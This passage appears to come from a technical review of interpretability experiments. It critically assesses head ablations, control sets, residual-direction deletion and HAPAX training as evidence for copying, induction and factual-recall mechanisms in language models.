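Xu counts both OLMo 1B tests as passes and the synthetic Pythia test as a weak pass. The intact OLMo model was right on only 20 of the 2,000 synthetic copying prompts (1%), and removing the five heads reduced this to 5. The rise in loss shows that the heads affect the model's predictions on these prompts, but the model almost never copied correctly even before the ablation. With only five controls, the distance of 1.83 standard deviations is also weaker evidence than it looks. It corresponds to a one-sided p-value of about 0.09 if control effects are normally distributed.

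In the synthetic Pythia test, Xu took the controls from the same seven layers as the candidates. Those layers have 56 heads, 25 of them candidates, so every control set of 25 came from the remaining 31, and any two sets must share at least 19 heads. The five control sets were therefore far from independent, and their spread is a poor measure of how much other heads could vary. Ablating the controls also did more than half as much damage as ablating the candidates. Xu considers the candidate cluster too diffuse to call a circuit in the usual sense.

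For OLMo on natural text, the candidates are 36.4 standard deviations from the controls because all five control sets changed the loss by nearly the same small amount. Ablating the candidates raised the loss by less than it did in the synthetic test, and with the spread of the synthetic controls, the same gap would be only 2.3 standard deviations. The 36.4 figure therefore shouldn't be read as the size of an effect, as Xu also warns.

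The choice of controls is also a problem. All ten candidates were in the first two of OLMo's 16 layers, while Xu's protocol draws controls from the whole model. A random set of ten would contain only about one head from those two layers on average, so its small effect could be due to most of its heads being in later layers. In the synthetic test, where the controls came from the first layer, removing five random heads raised the loss by 0.60 nats. The drop in accuracy from 27.8% to 10.4% is strong evidence that the ten heads matter to the model, but only a layer-matched control could show that they matter more than other heads in the same layers.

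OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of the 64 expert networks in each layer. Xu sorted the prompts by the experts they activated and looked for clusters of heads within each group. In one group of 637 prompts, the clusters matched the heads' attention patterns better than in any of ten random groupings. Xu reports a difference of 3.05 standard deviations from the random groupings, but with only ten of them, the rank-based p-value is 1/11, or about 0.09.

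Removing the 22 candidate heads from OLMoE lowered the loss, and lowered it more on the other prompts than on the group where Xu had found the cluster. Xu concludes that the heads' contribution to these predictions is mostly noise. Xu had used the random groupings to test whether the cluster was an accident of how he divided the prompts, not whether the model needs those heads.

The readouts for the removal conflict. Within the group, the correct token's logit fell by 1.52. Xu describes this as a change in the wrong direction, but under the protocol's criteria a falling logit counts as damage. The loss still improved because the softmax normalizer fell by more, about 2.17. The candidates fail because of the loss, and it would be misleading to say that every readout was evidence against them.

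### When no clean control exists

Removing random heads sometimes destroys the behaviour too. In GPT-Neo-125M, Wang removed a community of 32 heads and eliminated the induction gain. But removing layer-matched random sets destroyed a median of 97.1% of the gain, and removing random sets of 32 heads from outside the community destroyed 63.5%. In GPT-2 small, both kinds of control destroyed less than 3%. Wang suggests that GPT-Neo is unusually fragile because a single dimension of its residual stream holds 43% of the variance. He therefore treats the result as a caveat, not as evidence for the community. The community may still carry out copying in GPT-Neo, but general fragility could also explain the result. Removing fewer heads might separate the two explanations, if random sets of that size left copying intact.

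A large candidate set can also leave too few heads for a control. If a layer has $H$ heads and $n_\ell$ of them are candidates, a layer-matched control without candidates exists only if $n_\ell$ is at most $H/2$ in every layer. The number of different control sets is

$$N = \prod_\ell \binom{H-n_\ell}{n_\ell}$$

Choosing the same number of non-candidate heads from each layer gives 84 × 11 × 11 = 10,164 possible control sets for Huang's five heads in GPT-2, which is ample. If the candidates fill exactly half of every layer they occupy, only one control set is possible.

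In Pythia-2.8B, the community contains 443 of the model's 1,024 heads, including more than half of the heads in each of 17 layers. To match the number of heads in each layer, Wang had to include 222 of the community's heads in the control. Removing the community destroyed 97.1% of the induction gain, and removing the control destroyed 90.5%. Because half of the control's heads came from the community, the similar damage is not evidence against the community's role in induction.

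Ablating a control set of 443 heads from the remaining 581 destroyed only 2.9%, so the model does not stop copying just because 443 heads are removed. But the control heads are distributed differently across the layers than the community's heads, so the importance of particular layers could account for some of the gap. Any two such control sets also share at least 305 heads, which again makes five draws less informative than they appear. Dividing the community into smaller groups would make layer-matched controls possible, but could miss functions that several groups share.

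Summary statistics can hide a failed control even when the candidate set is small. In GPT-2 small, Wang removed 24 community heads while leaving the five induction heads and the main previous-token head in place. This destroyed 13.5% of the induction gain, compared with a median of 5.6% for five layer-matched controls, but one of those controls destroyed 36.1%. The p-value for the 24 heads is therefore at least 0.33, and the comparison gives no good reason to think that they matter more for copying than other heads in the same layers. With so few controls, researchers should report every result, because the median and average would not show that a random set did more damage than the candidates.

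## What removing copying heads does to copying and to perplexity

If a localization method has found the heads responsible for copying, removing them should ruin a model's predictions on repeated text and do little harm elsewhere. Wang tested this on GPT-2 small by mean-ablating three sets of heads: the five with the highest induction scores, the other 25 members of their community, and all 30 together. Wang then measured the loss on both blocks of the copying prompts and on ordinary text.

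| Heads removed | First-block loss | Second-block loss | Induction gain destroyed | Added natural-text loss | Natural-text perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.61 | 0.21 | – | – | – |
| Five induction heads | 12.51 | 7.65 | 60.8% | +0.09 | × 1.09 |
| Other 25 community heads | 12.42 | 9.06 | 72.9% | +0.31 | × 1.36 |
| All 30 | 12.41 | 11.76 | 94.7% | +0.51 | × 1.67 |

Loss on the first block hardly changes, so at least 98% of the fall in the gain comes from worse predictions on the repeat. The typical probability of the correct repeated token drops from 0.81 to about 1 in 2,100 without the five induction heads, and to 1 in 128,000 without all 30 heads, which is worse than a uniform guess. Removing layer-matched control sets destroys at most 1.4% of the gain for sets of five heads and 4.9% for sets of 30. Removing the five induction heads, the previous-token head L4H11 and the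 other 24 members separately destroys 76.2% of the gain in total, less than the 94.7% destroyed by removing the whole community together. Wang interprets this gap as a sign of redundancy, which is discussed in a later section.

An average loss of 7.65 nats could mean that the model copies every token much less reliably, in which case all copying depends partly on the five heads. The model could also still copy 40% of the tokens as well as before and fail completely on the rest, since 0.4 × 0.21 + 0.6 × 12.5 is about 7.6. Some copying would then not depend on those heads at all. Accuracy on the second block would distinguish between these cases.

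### What the text cost includes

Removing the five heads raises perplexity by 9% on natural text and about 1,700-fold on the repeated block. Removing all 30 heads raises it by 67% and about 100,000-fold. The smaller set is more selective because removing it adds 7.44 nats to the loss on the repeated block and only 0.09 nats on natural text, a ratio of about 80 to 1. Going from five heads to 30 adds another 4.11 nats on the repeated block and 0.42 on natural text, a ratio of about 10 to 1. A researcher who wants to eliminate copying has to remove the whole community of 30 heads, but removing only the five gives better evidence of specificity.

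Removing heads that only copy would still raise the loss on ordinary text. If 3% of tokens depended on copying and the loss on each rose by 3 nats, the average loss would rise by 0.09 nats. For the average to rise by 0.51 nats, 17% of tokens would have to be affected that much. Wang did not measure the natural-text loss separately for tokens that repeat an earlier sequence, so the heads may only copy, or they may also do other work.

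The 0.51-nat increase in loss on natural text also has no control. Wang measured how much removing random sets of heads damages copying, but not how much it raises this loss, so it is unclear whether the increase is large for removing 30 heads in those layers.

Wang measured how removing MLP neurons affects both copying and natural text, using random neurons as a control. Wang ranked the neurons by how strongly their output can reach the five induction heads, then removed the top 1,000, which is 2.7% of the total. In GPT-2 small this reduced the induction gain by 19.5%, while removing matched random neurons reduced it by a median of 0.1%. Loss on natural text rose by 0.11 nats, compared with 0.05 for random neurons. In Pythia-160m, removing the top 1,000 reduced the induction gain by 37.1% and quadrupled perplexity on natural text, while removing random neurons raised perplexity by only 9%.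 The selected neurons in Pythia-160m therefore matter for much more than copying. Removing only the top 100 reduced the gain by less than 1% in either model, so the contribution to copying is spread across many neurons.

### The same removal in other models

Wang repeated the head ablations in five more models. In each model, the five heads are those with the highest induction scores, and the community is the one that contains most of them.

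| Model | Community | Gain destroyed, five heads | Gain destroyed, community | Second-block loss: intact / without five / without community |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 30 of 144 heads | 60.8% | 94.7% | 0.21 / 7.65 / 11.76 |
| GPT-2-medium | 47 of 384 | 4.7% | 93.4% | 0.20 / 0.62 / 11.70 |
| GPT-2-large | 184 of 720 | 3.6% | 108.5% | 0.24 / 0.59 / 15.77 |
| GPT-Neo-125M | 32 of 144 | 63.7% | 101.3% | 0.42 / 9.11 / 15.33 |
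| Pythia-160m | 25 of 144 | 60.0% | 86.2% | 7.33 / 17.34 / 22.10 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 443 of 1,024 | 41.3% | 97.1% | 0.41 / 5.43 / 12.31 |

The five heads appear central to copying in GPT-2 small but almost irrelevant in GPT-2-medium. The fact that five heads are a smaller share of a larger model can't fully explain this difference, because Pythia-2.8B has more heads than either of the larger GPT-2 models and loses 41.3% of its gain. GPT-2-medium may have many more than five induction heads, or other heads may compensate when the top five are missing. Removing the top 10, 20 and 40 heads would show how many must be removed to disrupt copying, but not which explanation is right.

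The 4.7% figure also understates the effect. In GPT-2-medium, the typical probability of the correct repeated token falls from 0.82 to 0.54, a loss of about a third. This change is small on a scale that runs to more than 12 nats.

Removing GPT-2-large's community destroys more than 100% of the gain, because the repeated block becomes harder to predict than the first one. First-block loss also rises by 2.2 nats, and natural-text loss rises by 4.8, which multiplies perplexity by about 120. These increases show that the ablation broke the model as a whole, including its copying. Wang reports the change in natural-text loss only for GPT-2 small and GPT-2-large, so the selectivity of the other four removals is unknown. In GPT-Neo, even the controls abolished copying, as the previous section described.

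Pythia-160m has a different problem, which is that it barely copies to begin with. Its second-block loss of 7.33 nats corresponds to a probability of about 1 in 1,500 for the correct token. Its gain is large only because its first-block loss is 24.55 nats, more than twice the loss of a uniform guess. The community also contains only three of the five induction heads. Removing those three destroys 18.5% of the gain, compared with 60.0% for all five, so the two missing heads evidently matter a good deal.

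### Whether 443 heads localize anything

The community in Pythia-2.8B contains 443 heads, 43% of the model's total. Removing them destroys 97.1% of the gain, while removing 443 heads from outside the community destroys only 2.9%, so the loss depends on which heads are removed and not just on how many. But this doesn't show how many of the community's heads are needed, because the result would be the same if 60 of them did all the copying. Removing four of its induction heads destroys 35.7% of the gain, which suggests that some members matter more than others.

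The size of the community also depends partly on the algorithm. Louvain has a resolution setting that determines how finely it divides a network, and Wang used the default. A finer division might isolate a smaller group whose removal destroys nearly as much copying. Researchers could also remove members in steps and report the smallest set they find whose removal eliminates the gain. Until someone does this, the result for Pythia-2.8B is better described as ruling out most of the other 581 heads than as finding the ones that copy.

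In GPT-2 small and elsewhere, Wang ablated only the community whose function was already known. The other four communities in GPT-2 small remain untested. The random controls draw heads from several communities, and removing a whole community could do more harm than removing the same number of heads from several, so copying might depend on a second community as well. The experiment also provides no evidence that the method can find the heads behind a behaviour that researchers have not already traced to particular heads, which would be its main use. Wang acknowledges that the validation covers only one ability.

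### Deleting two directions from the residual stream

As mentioned earlier, Wang also tried to abolish copying by deleting two directions from the residual stream while leaving all the heads in place. A direction here is a fixed pattern across the stream's entries, and deleting it means that no component can use it to pass on information. The procedure has three steps:

1. Add up how strongly each direction couples to the matrices of all the heads, the input embeddings and the output matrix, and find the ten leading directions.
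2. From these, choose the two that carry the most information about position relative to information about tokens.
3. Stack the two directions as the columns of a matrix $V$, and replace the stream $x$ by $x - VV^{\top}x$ at the input of every layer and before the output.

The reasoning behind the second step is that copying requires the model to find an earlier position, while directions that carry token content matter for every prediction.

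| Model | Gain destroyed | Added natural-text loss | Perplexity multiplied by | Random directions: gain destroyed / added text loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 92.3% | +1.6 | 5 | 0.2% / +0.1 |
| GPT-2-medium | 82.5% | +3.4 | 30 | 1.3% / +0.1 |
| GPT-2-large | 81.8% | +1.3 | 4 | 0.1% / 0.0 |
| Pythia-160m | 95.8% | +8.1 | 3,300 | 3.0% / +0.2 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 85.9% | +9.7 | 16,000 | 0.2% / 0.0 |
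| Pythia-6.9B | 89.5% | +8.6 | 5,400 | 0.2% / 0.0 |

Deleting two of 4,096 dimensions removes 89.5% of the copying in Pythia-6.9B, while random deletions have almost no effect. This shows that the two directions matter, but not that they matter specifically for copying. In Pythia-2.8B, the added 9.7 nats of loss almost certainly make the model worse at predicting ordinary text than a uniform guess, which has a loss of about 10.8 nats. A model in that state has lost nearly every ability, so it could hardly still copy.

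The random control can't exclude this, because it doesn't harm predictions on ordinary text either. In GPT-2 small, two random directions contain on average 2/768, or 0.3%, of a vector's squared length, so deleting them leaves the residual stream almost unchanged. The chosen directions come from a list of those that the model's components use most, so deleting them is likely to cause broad damage. A test of selectivity should compare them with other directions whose deletion harms predictions on ordinary text as much.

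Wang's comparisons with other methods partly fill this gap, and the results are mixed. In Pythia-2.8B, deleting the two directions along which the stream varies most with position destroyed 87.9% of the gain and raised text loss by 6.5 nats, which is more damage to copying and less to text prediction than deleting Wang's directions caused. In Pythia-6.9B, however, deleting the two coordinates with the largest values raised text loss by 8.4 nats, almost as much as deleting Wang's directions, but destroyed only 36.5% of the gain. At least in that model, Wang's directions are therefore more closely tied to copying than some equally harmful alternatives. Removing heads is still more selective where both figures exist. In GPT-2 small, removing the 30 heads destroys slightly more copying than deleting the two directions and raises text loss by about a third as much.

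### Copying and learning from examples

A model that can no longer repeat random tokens may still learn a task from examples in the prompt. Researchers call this few-shot ability "in-context learning", but Olsson and colleagues used the term for the tendency of loss to fall later in a text. Yin and Steinhardt measured both in twelve models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters, after removing up to 20% of the heads, chosen by induction score or by function-vector score. They tested few-shot learning with 100 prompts per task. They measured the fall in loss as the loss at the 50th token minus the loss at the 500th, averaged over 10,000 texts.

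As the previous section reported, few-shot accuracy in models with more than 1 billion parameters depended on function-vector heads but hardly on induction heads, provided that the ablation spared the top function-vector heads. In the smallest model, both kinds of head mattered about equally for few-shot accuracy. In models above 345 million parameters, however, removing induction heads affected the difference in loss more than removing function-vector heads did, although the gap narrowed with model size.

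The small effect on few-shot accuracy shows that accuracy doesn't depend much on heads that do induction and little else. The protected function-vector heads typically rank around the 90th to 95th percentile by induction score, so some of them may also perform induction, and the experiment doesn't rule out that the remaining heads use it.

Yin and Steinhardt also tracked the heads through training in the Pythia models. Induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000 and function-vector heads at around step 16,000. Many function-vector heads had high induction scores early on, which then declined. Yin and Steinhardt suggest that learning induction may help a model develop the function-vector mechanism. If so, copying heads could matter for how a model acquires few-shot learning even if the trained model can do without them.

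### Copying tokens and copying meanings

In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) found that language models copy using both token induction heads, which copy the next token, and concept induction heads, which copy a whole word or name. The word "waxwing", for example, consists of the tokens "w", "ax" and "wing". When a model is about to repeat it, a token induction head attends to "w", while a concept induction head attends to "wing", where the model has assembled the meaning of the whole word.

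Feucht and colleagues used activation patching to find concept heads. They took a head's output from a prompt that repeats a name, inserted it into a prompt without the repeat, and measured the probability of the name's second token. A head that raises the probability of a token two steps ahead probably carries information about more than the next token. To find token heads, they used random tokens and measured the probability of the first token.

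The researchers then removed the top token heads or the top concept heads from four models with about 7 to 8 billion parameters. Each task had 1,024 prompts, which listed ten words followed by the same words again or by their translations, synonyms or antonyms. In Llama-2-7B, removing token heads destroyed the copying of nonsense sequences but left translation, synonyms and antonyms intact. Removing concept heads damaged those three tasks but not nonsense copying. The model could still copy lists of English words after either removal, because either kind of head is enough for that task.

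Each list of heads acts as a control for the other. If removing token heads had disrupted the model generally, translation should have suffered too. If translation were just the more fragile task, it should have failed first in both cases. This pattern is stronger evidence of specificity than a comparison with random heads, because removing those usually causes little damage of any kind. The pattern did not hold in Pythia-6.9B, where removing token heads also damaged translation, synonyms and antonyms. Feucht and colleagues suggest that the two routes may be partly fused in this model, which was trained on 0.3 trillion tokens, compared with at least 2 trillion for the others.

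With 32 token heads removed, models paraphrased text they should have repeated. Llama-2-7B kept the meaning of a passage about a poet's lines but changed the order of phrases and replaced "in many cases" with "many times". Llama-3-8B rewrote a code loop as an equivalent one-line expression. These outputs fail an exact-match test of copying, although they preserve most of the content.

The two routes may help explain why removing GPT-2 small's five induction heads raises perplexity so little on ordinary text. Random tokens have no meaning to copy, so they test only the token route, whereas a repeated name or phrase in natural text may also be copied through the meaning route. This is a conjecture, since Feucht and colleagues did not study GPT-2, but it is a reason not to assume that a large drop in copying on random tokens means an equal drop in real text.

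Function-vector heads have a separate role in translation. When Feucht and colleagues inserted the concept heads' outputs from a Spanish-to-Italian prompt into a Japanese-to-Chinese one, Llama-2-7B produced the Spanish prompt's word in Chinese. Inserting function-vector heads' outputs from one translation prompt into another changed the output language but kept the word. Translation therefore needs both concept heads, which carry the content, and function-vector heads, which carry the task, and removing either kind lowers the score.

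### Recalling a list in order

To repeat a list in order after seeing examples, a model must both recognize the task and copy. Bajaj and colleagues tested this with lists of 14 different letters. Each prompt showed nine lists, each followed by its exact repetition, and then a tenth list for the model to repeat. They measured the probability that, after recalling one letter, the model continues with the next one in the list. With no heads removed, this probability was 0.98 for the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B and 0.97 for the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-7B. Removing the 50 heads with the highest induction scores lowered it to 0.28 for Llama, while removing 50 random heads lowered it only to 0.90.

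The results for three other versions of the models show how much depends on the number of heads:

| Model | Heads removed by | None | 10 | 25 | 50 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, instruction-tuned | induction score | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.00 | 0.25 |
| | random choice | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Qwen, base | induction score | 0.97 | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.00 | 0.08 |
| | random choice | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.17 |
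| Llama, base | induction score | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.54 | 0.64 | 0.10 |
| | random choice | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.46 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

In instruction-tuned Qwen, the contrast between removing 50 induction heads and removing 50 random heads is as clear as it could be. When 100 heads are removed, random removal does just as much damage. In base Llama, removing 25 random heads does slightly more damage than removing the top 25 induction heads. The evidence that ordered recall depends on induction heads is good overall, but a study that reported only one of these comparisons could have made it look either conclusive or absent. The random heads also came from outside the top 300 by induction score, which makes the test easier to pass.

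The same ablations had different effects when Bajaj and colleagues gave the models a list of 500 words and then repeated one of them, without examples. Instruction-tuned Llama gave the word that had followed it in the list a probability of only about 0.0006, so there was almost no copying to remove, and ablating up to 300 induction heads made little difference. Ablating random heads often raised the probability of the correct word, from 0.001 to 0.009 in base Llama when 100 were removed. Bajaj and colleagues suggest that some of the removed heads normally suppress copying. Checking whether ablation raises the probability, as well as whether it lowers it, can therefore reveal heads that would otherwise be missed.

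They also tried what they call mean ablation, which reduced copying less. Unlike the mean ablation described earlier, this fixes the head's attention scores, rather than its output, at their average. The head then attends evenly to the whole prompt and still writes a mixture of the words in it, so this ablation removes only part of what the head computes from the input.

### Models trained without a reward for copying

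An ablation removes copying heads after other parts of the model have developed alongside them. Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, intervened during training instead. Their method, HAPAX, leaves a token out of the training loss if it completes a pair of adjacent tokens that has already occurred in the same context. If "Harry Potter" appears twice, for example, the second "Potter" does not count toward the loss. They trained two 1-billion-parameter models on the same 41.7 billion tokens, one normally and one with HAPAX, which excluded 31.7% of the tokens from the loss.

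Training with HAPAX reduced accuracy on repeated random tokens by 66% relative to the normal model. Having fewer training signals did not cause this drop. After 5,000 steps, accuracy was 93.7% with normal training, 93.5% with the same number of tokens excluded at random, and 13.3% with HAPAX. In the normal model, 12 heads had an induction score above 0.8 at some point in training, compared with one in the HAPAX model.

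The HAPAX model did few-shot learning almost as well as the normal model, with an average accuracy of 19.5% compared with 20.6%. Şahin and colleagues tested both on 34 tasks that require generating an answer, such as naming a country's capital, with five examples per prompt. Together with Yin and Steinhardt's ablations, this is good evidence that this kind of few-shot learning does not require strong token copying, either during training or in the finished model. The main comparison used only one training run per method, but further runs and a pair of models with 2.8 billion parameters showed similar trends.

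Copying does help on some tasks, which the averages don't show. In a sentiment task with few possible labels, the correct label usually appears in the examples, and a model can score well by copying a frequent one. The normal model scored 64.6% on this task and the HAPAX model 17.4%. When Şahin and colleagues chose examples that never contained the correct label, the normal model fell to 2.7% and the HAPAX model rose to 36.8%. Across all 34 tasks, this change put the HAPAX model ahead, 22.1% to 15.1%. However, the second test penalizes copying because every label in the examples is wrong. For ablation studies, this means that removing induction heads can lower a few-shot score simply because the model could previously copy the correct label from the examples.

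The experiment also gives a rough scale for judging how much ablation raises GPT-2's loss on text. After 5,000 steps, the loss on held-out text was 3.76 nats with HAPAX and 2.70 with random exclusion. This difference of 1.06 nats means nearly three times the perplexity. If it came entirely from the 31.7% of tokens that complete an earlier pair, the loss on those tokens would be about 3.3 nats higher on average. By this standard, lost copying could account for the entire 0.51-nat increase in GPT-2 small's loss when its community is removed.

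The comparison is loose, because Wang's text samples were only 256 tokens long and contained fewer repeats than longer ones would. HAPAX training also actively discourages copying. Whenever the current token has occurred before and the next token counts towards the loss, the next token differs from every earlier continuation, so copying is always wrong there. Consistent with this, six of the ten heads with the highest induction scores in the HAPAX model lowered the probability of the repeated token, compared with two in the normal model. The 1.06 nats therefore probably overstate what a model would lose if it merely stopped copying. Only splitting GPT-2's own text loss into repeated and new continuations would show how much of its 0.51 nats is due to copying.

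## Factual recall as a comparison and as a target

Factual recall is a useful comparison for copying because the answer comes from the model's weights, not from the prompt. If removing the copying heads stops the model from copying but not from recalling facts, general damage to the model is a less likely explanation. Researchers can also study recall itself by looking for heads whose removal destroys it.

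### How a fact reaches the last position

*Late Attention Layers Alone Can Copy Entity Tokens* (2026) summarizes the usual account of recall, in which MLPs play a major role. When a model completes "The capital of France is", MLPs at the subject's position add information about France to the residual stream, and attention heads in later layers extract the capital and move it to the last position.

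Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict*, tested this in GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, by zeroing the outputs of about five neighbouring layers at a time. Removing early MLPs greatly lowered the probability of the model's answer, while removing late MLPs made little difference. Attention mattered most at the last position, in the middle and late layers. Their prompts also contained a false statement, but Teplica, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *SCIURus*, found a similar pattern for plain questions in eight Llama and Gemma models. The important locations were the subject's tokens in earlier layers and the last token in later ones.

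Factual recall also needs attention heads, because only attention moves information between token positions. Removing copying heads should leave recall intact only if other heads can move the fact between positions.

*Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) describes a circuit that Gemma-3-12B uses to evaluate answers, in which heads and MLPs have different effects. Removing the circuit's three heads destroyed the model's performance on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, but did not affect its recall on fill-in prompts. Removing the whole circuit, including its MLPs, lowered recall by 13 percentage points more than removing a matched random set. A lower exam score is therefore weak evidence that a model has lost facts, because choosing between answers takes more than recall.

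### Retrieval heads that recall can do without

Gema and colleagues used recall as a comparison when they tested LOCOS, which scores heads by how much they write from the relevant passage towards the answer. Their main test was NoLiMa, a benchmark that hides a statement in 1,000 to 5,000 tokens of text and asks a question that requires understanding the statement, not just repeating it. They chose heads on one set of trials and ablated them on 800 others. They measured success with ROUGE-L, which is based on the longest sequence of words shared by the model's answer and the correct answer.

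The intact Qwen3-8B scored 0.401. After ablation it scored as follows:

| How the heads were chosen | 5 heads removed | 50 heads removed |
|---|---|---|
| LOCOS | 0.321 | 0.000 |
| Token matching on literal retrieval | 0.406 | 0.292 |
| Token matching on NoLiMa | 0.428 | 0.337 |
| LOCOS formula with attention weights only | – | 0.148 |

Earlier detectors of retrieval heads used token matching. Removing random heads left the score between 0.358 and 0.402. LOCOS clearly found heads that matter for this task, but measuring what a head writes explains only part of its advantage over the existing detectors. Removing the heads selected by the attention-only version, which Gema and colleagues built as a control, also did much more damage than removing those selected by token matching.

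The result largely held in other models. Removing the top 50 LOCOS heads brought the score close to zero in five of six models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and OLMo-3.1 families, and to 0.077 in the sixth, Qwen3-32B. The methods ranked differently in Gemma-3-27B, which still scored 0.369 after 20 removals with LOCOS, compared with 0.118 with the attention-only version.

Results were more mixed on two other long-context tests: MuSiQue, which requires combining facts from several paragraphs, and BABILong, which requires following objects through a story. In Qwen3-8B, removing the 50 heads lowered accuracy from 0.55 to 0.08 on MuSiQue and from 0.62 to 0.20 on BABILong. Across all six models and both tests, removing LOCOS heads lowered accuracy the most in six of twelve comparisons. Removing random heads changed accuracy by more than 0.05 in only one.

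Factual recall and simple arithmetic stayed near their original levels, and LOCOS had the highest peak dissociation score in every model. Each peak is a best case because it comes from the number of removals that most favours the method.

Removing the heads also impaired literal retrieval, where the answer is in the text word for word, in five of the six models, so the heads are not specific to non-literal retrieval. The comparison with recall is therefore relevant to copying, although these heads do more than copy.

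The way Gema and colleagues ablated heads weakens this comparison, because it removes much less information from a short recall question than from a long retrieval prompt. They replaced each head's query with a constant, which by their account makes the head's attention roughly even across the prompt. Some of the input still gets through, as with the attention ablation that Bajaj and colleagues tried, and how much depends on the length of the prompt. A 12-token statement in a 3,000-token text gets about 0.4% of the attention, so its content is almost lost, while a single token in a ten-token question such as "Which country does Paris belong to?" still gets about 10%.

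Prompt length also leaves open the possibility that the ablation impairs the processing of long texts in general. Putting the recall questions after several thousand tokens of unrelated text would address both problems. If the model could still recall the facts after ablation, the case for retrieval-specific heads would be much stronger.

A closer comparison keeps the task the same and changes only whether the prompt contains the answer. *Unifying Attention Heads and Task Vectors via Hidden State Geometry* (2025) did this for classification with worked examples. Removing induction heads normally lowered accuracy more than removing previous-token heads did, but the order reversed when none of the examples had the correct label. Differences in task or format cannot explain this reversal, which supports the view that induction heads matter most when there is something to copy.

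### When one removal destroys recall

Venkatesh (2026), in *Architecture, Not Scale*, targeted factual recall. He collected 493 facts with single-token answers and counted how many heads he had to remove, in order of importance, before accuracy fell by 80%. He did this once with all the facts a given model could recall and once with only those that all three models in its family could recall.

| Model | Total heads | Removals, model's own facts | Removals, shared facts |
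|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 144 | 135 | 135 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 384 | 36 | 50 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 1,024 | 4 | 93 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 336 | 1 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 336 | 1 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 784 | 1 | 1 |

Breaking recall took 50 removals in Pythia-1.4B and one in Qwen2.5-1.5B, though the models are similar in size. Venkatesh attributes the gap to grouped-query attention, in which a shared key-value head can become a bottleneck. Of the two models, only Qwen2.5 uses it.

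This explanation is plausible, but comparing the counts directly makes the difference look too large. Disabling one key-value head in Qwen2.5-1.5B affects six query heads, so it is fairer to compare 50 query heads with six. The families also differ in training data, and Venkatesh gave Pythia sentences to complete but gave Qwen questions to answer. The sets of shared facts were different, with 84 for Pythia and 230 for Qwen. Venkatesh acknowledges that isolating the effect of grouped-query attention would require matched models trained with and without it.

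Some of the figures also conflict. The table gives one removal for Qwen2.5-0.5B, but the text gives eight and describes a sharp transition between this model and the larger ones. If the table is right, there is no such transition in the number of removals. In Pythia-6.9B, removing layer 16 reportedly destroys all recall of the model's own facts, while removing any single layer destroys at most 30% of recall on the shared facts. The shared facts are a subset of the model's own, so the two statements can't both be true of the same ablation and the same measure of accuracy.

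Pythia-160M loses 80% of its accuracy only after 135 of its 144 heads are removed, so it may be answering some questions without using the subject. Venkatesh kept facts for which the correct answer was among the model's top three predictions, and a small model could sometimes meet that criterion by guessing common answers of the right type.

### Fact storage or general damage?

In the two larger Qwen models, the critical head is in layer 0, the first layer. Removing attention there lowered recall by 97.2% in Qwen2.5-1.5B and 92.8% in Qwen2.5-7B. The paper attributes these figures to removing a single key-value head in one place and all of the layer's heads in another, so it is unclear whether removing one key-value head is enough to cause these drops.

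Either way, the facts are unlikely to be in those heads. A layer-0 head reads the residual stream before any other component has added to it. At the position of "France", the stream contains only the token and possibly its position, and at the position of "capital" it contains nothing about France. The head can move information between the two positions, but later layers have to combine that information to look up France's capital. Layer-0 heads more likely prepare the input, for example by joining the tokens of a long name.

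Results on the other tasks also suggest that layer 0 has a general role. In the same two models, it contained the most important head for indirect object identification. Removing that head from Qwen2.5-1.5B changed the logit difference between the right and wrong names from 1.37 to −1.03, so the model preferred the wrong name. The wrong name occurs twice in these sentences, and a damaged model might simply favour the more frequent name. Indirect object identification has little to do with facts about countries, so a layer that is critical for both probably supplies something that many abilities need.

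Venkatesh's controls are inconclusive. Removing heads in other layers of Qwen2.5-1.5B did not reduce recall, but this shows only that layer 0 is unusually important. Layer 0 has only one other key-value head that could be removed as a layer-matched control. He also does not report the model's loss on ordinary text. Teplica and colleagues warn that zeroing an early or late MLP layer can severely damage a model's ability to produce coherent language, and zeroing early attention could do the same.

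The simplest test would be to measure perplexity after removing the head. If the model can no longer predict ordinary text, the drop in recall would be little evidence that the head has a specific role in recalling facts. Mean ablation, which replaces the head's output with its average, would show whether recall dropped because the model lost the head's usual output. Researchers could also replace the head's output on a prompt about France with its output on a prompt about Japan. If the answer changed from "Paris" to "Tokyo", the head would carry information that identifies the country, though not necessarily the fact itself.

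### When the prompt contradicts the weights

Copying and recall compete when a prompt contains a false statement, as in "The capital of France is Rome. What is the capital of France?" Removing copying heads may then make "Paris" more likely without improving recall. Suppose "Paris" has a logit of 2 and "Rome" has a logit of 3, which includes +4 from the copying heads. If these are the only two possible answers, the probability of "Paris" is 27%. Removing the copying heads lowers the logit of "Rome" to −1 and raises the probability of "Paris" to 95%, even though the logit of "Paris" is still 2.

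Jin and colleagues found large effects of this kind. They used path patching, a form of activation patching that isolates a head's direct effect, to find "context heads" that favour the answer in the prompt and "memory heads" that favour the remembered one. They then zeroed one group or the other in eight models and tested them on questions about capitals that the models answered correctly when the prompt contained no false statement. Removing context heads raised the average share of remembered answers from 49.7% to 93.7%. Removing memory heads raised the share of answers taken from the prompt from 50.3% to 88.8%.

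The heads that Jin and colleagues found using capitals also affected answers about other facts, but less strongly. In GPT-2 XL, removing context heads raised the share of remembered answers from 42.2% to 74.4% for official languages and from 37.2% to 50.9% for countries. Jin and colleagues did not test how the removals affected the models' other abilities, so the results show that the heads help control which answer a model gives, but not that this is all they do.

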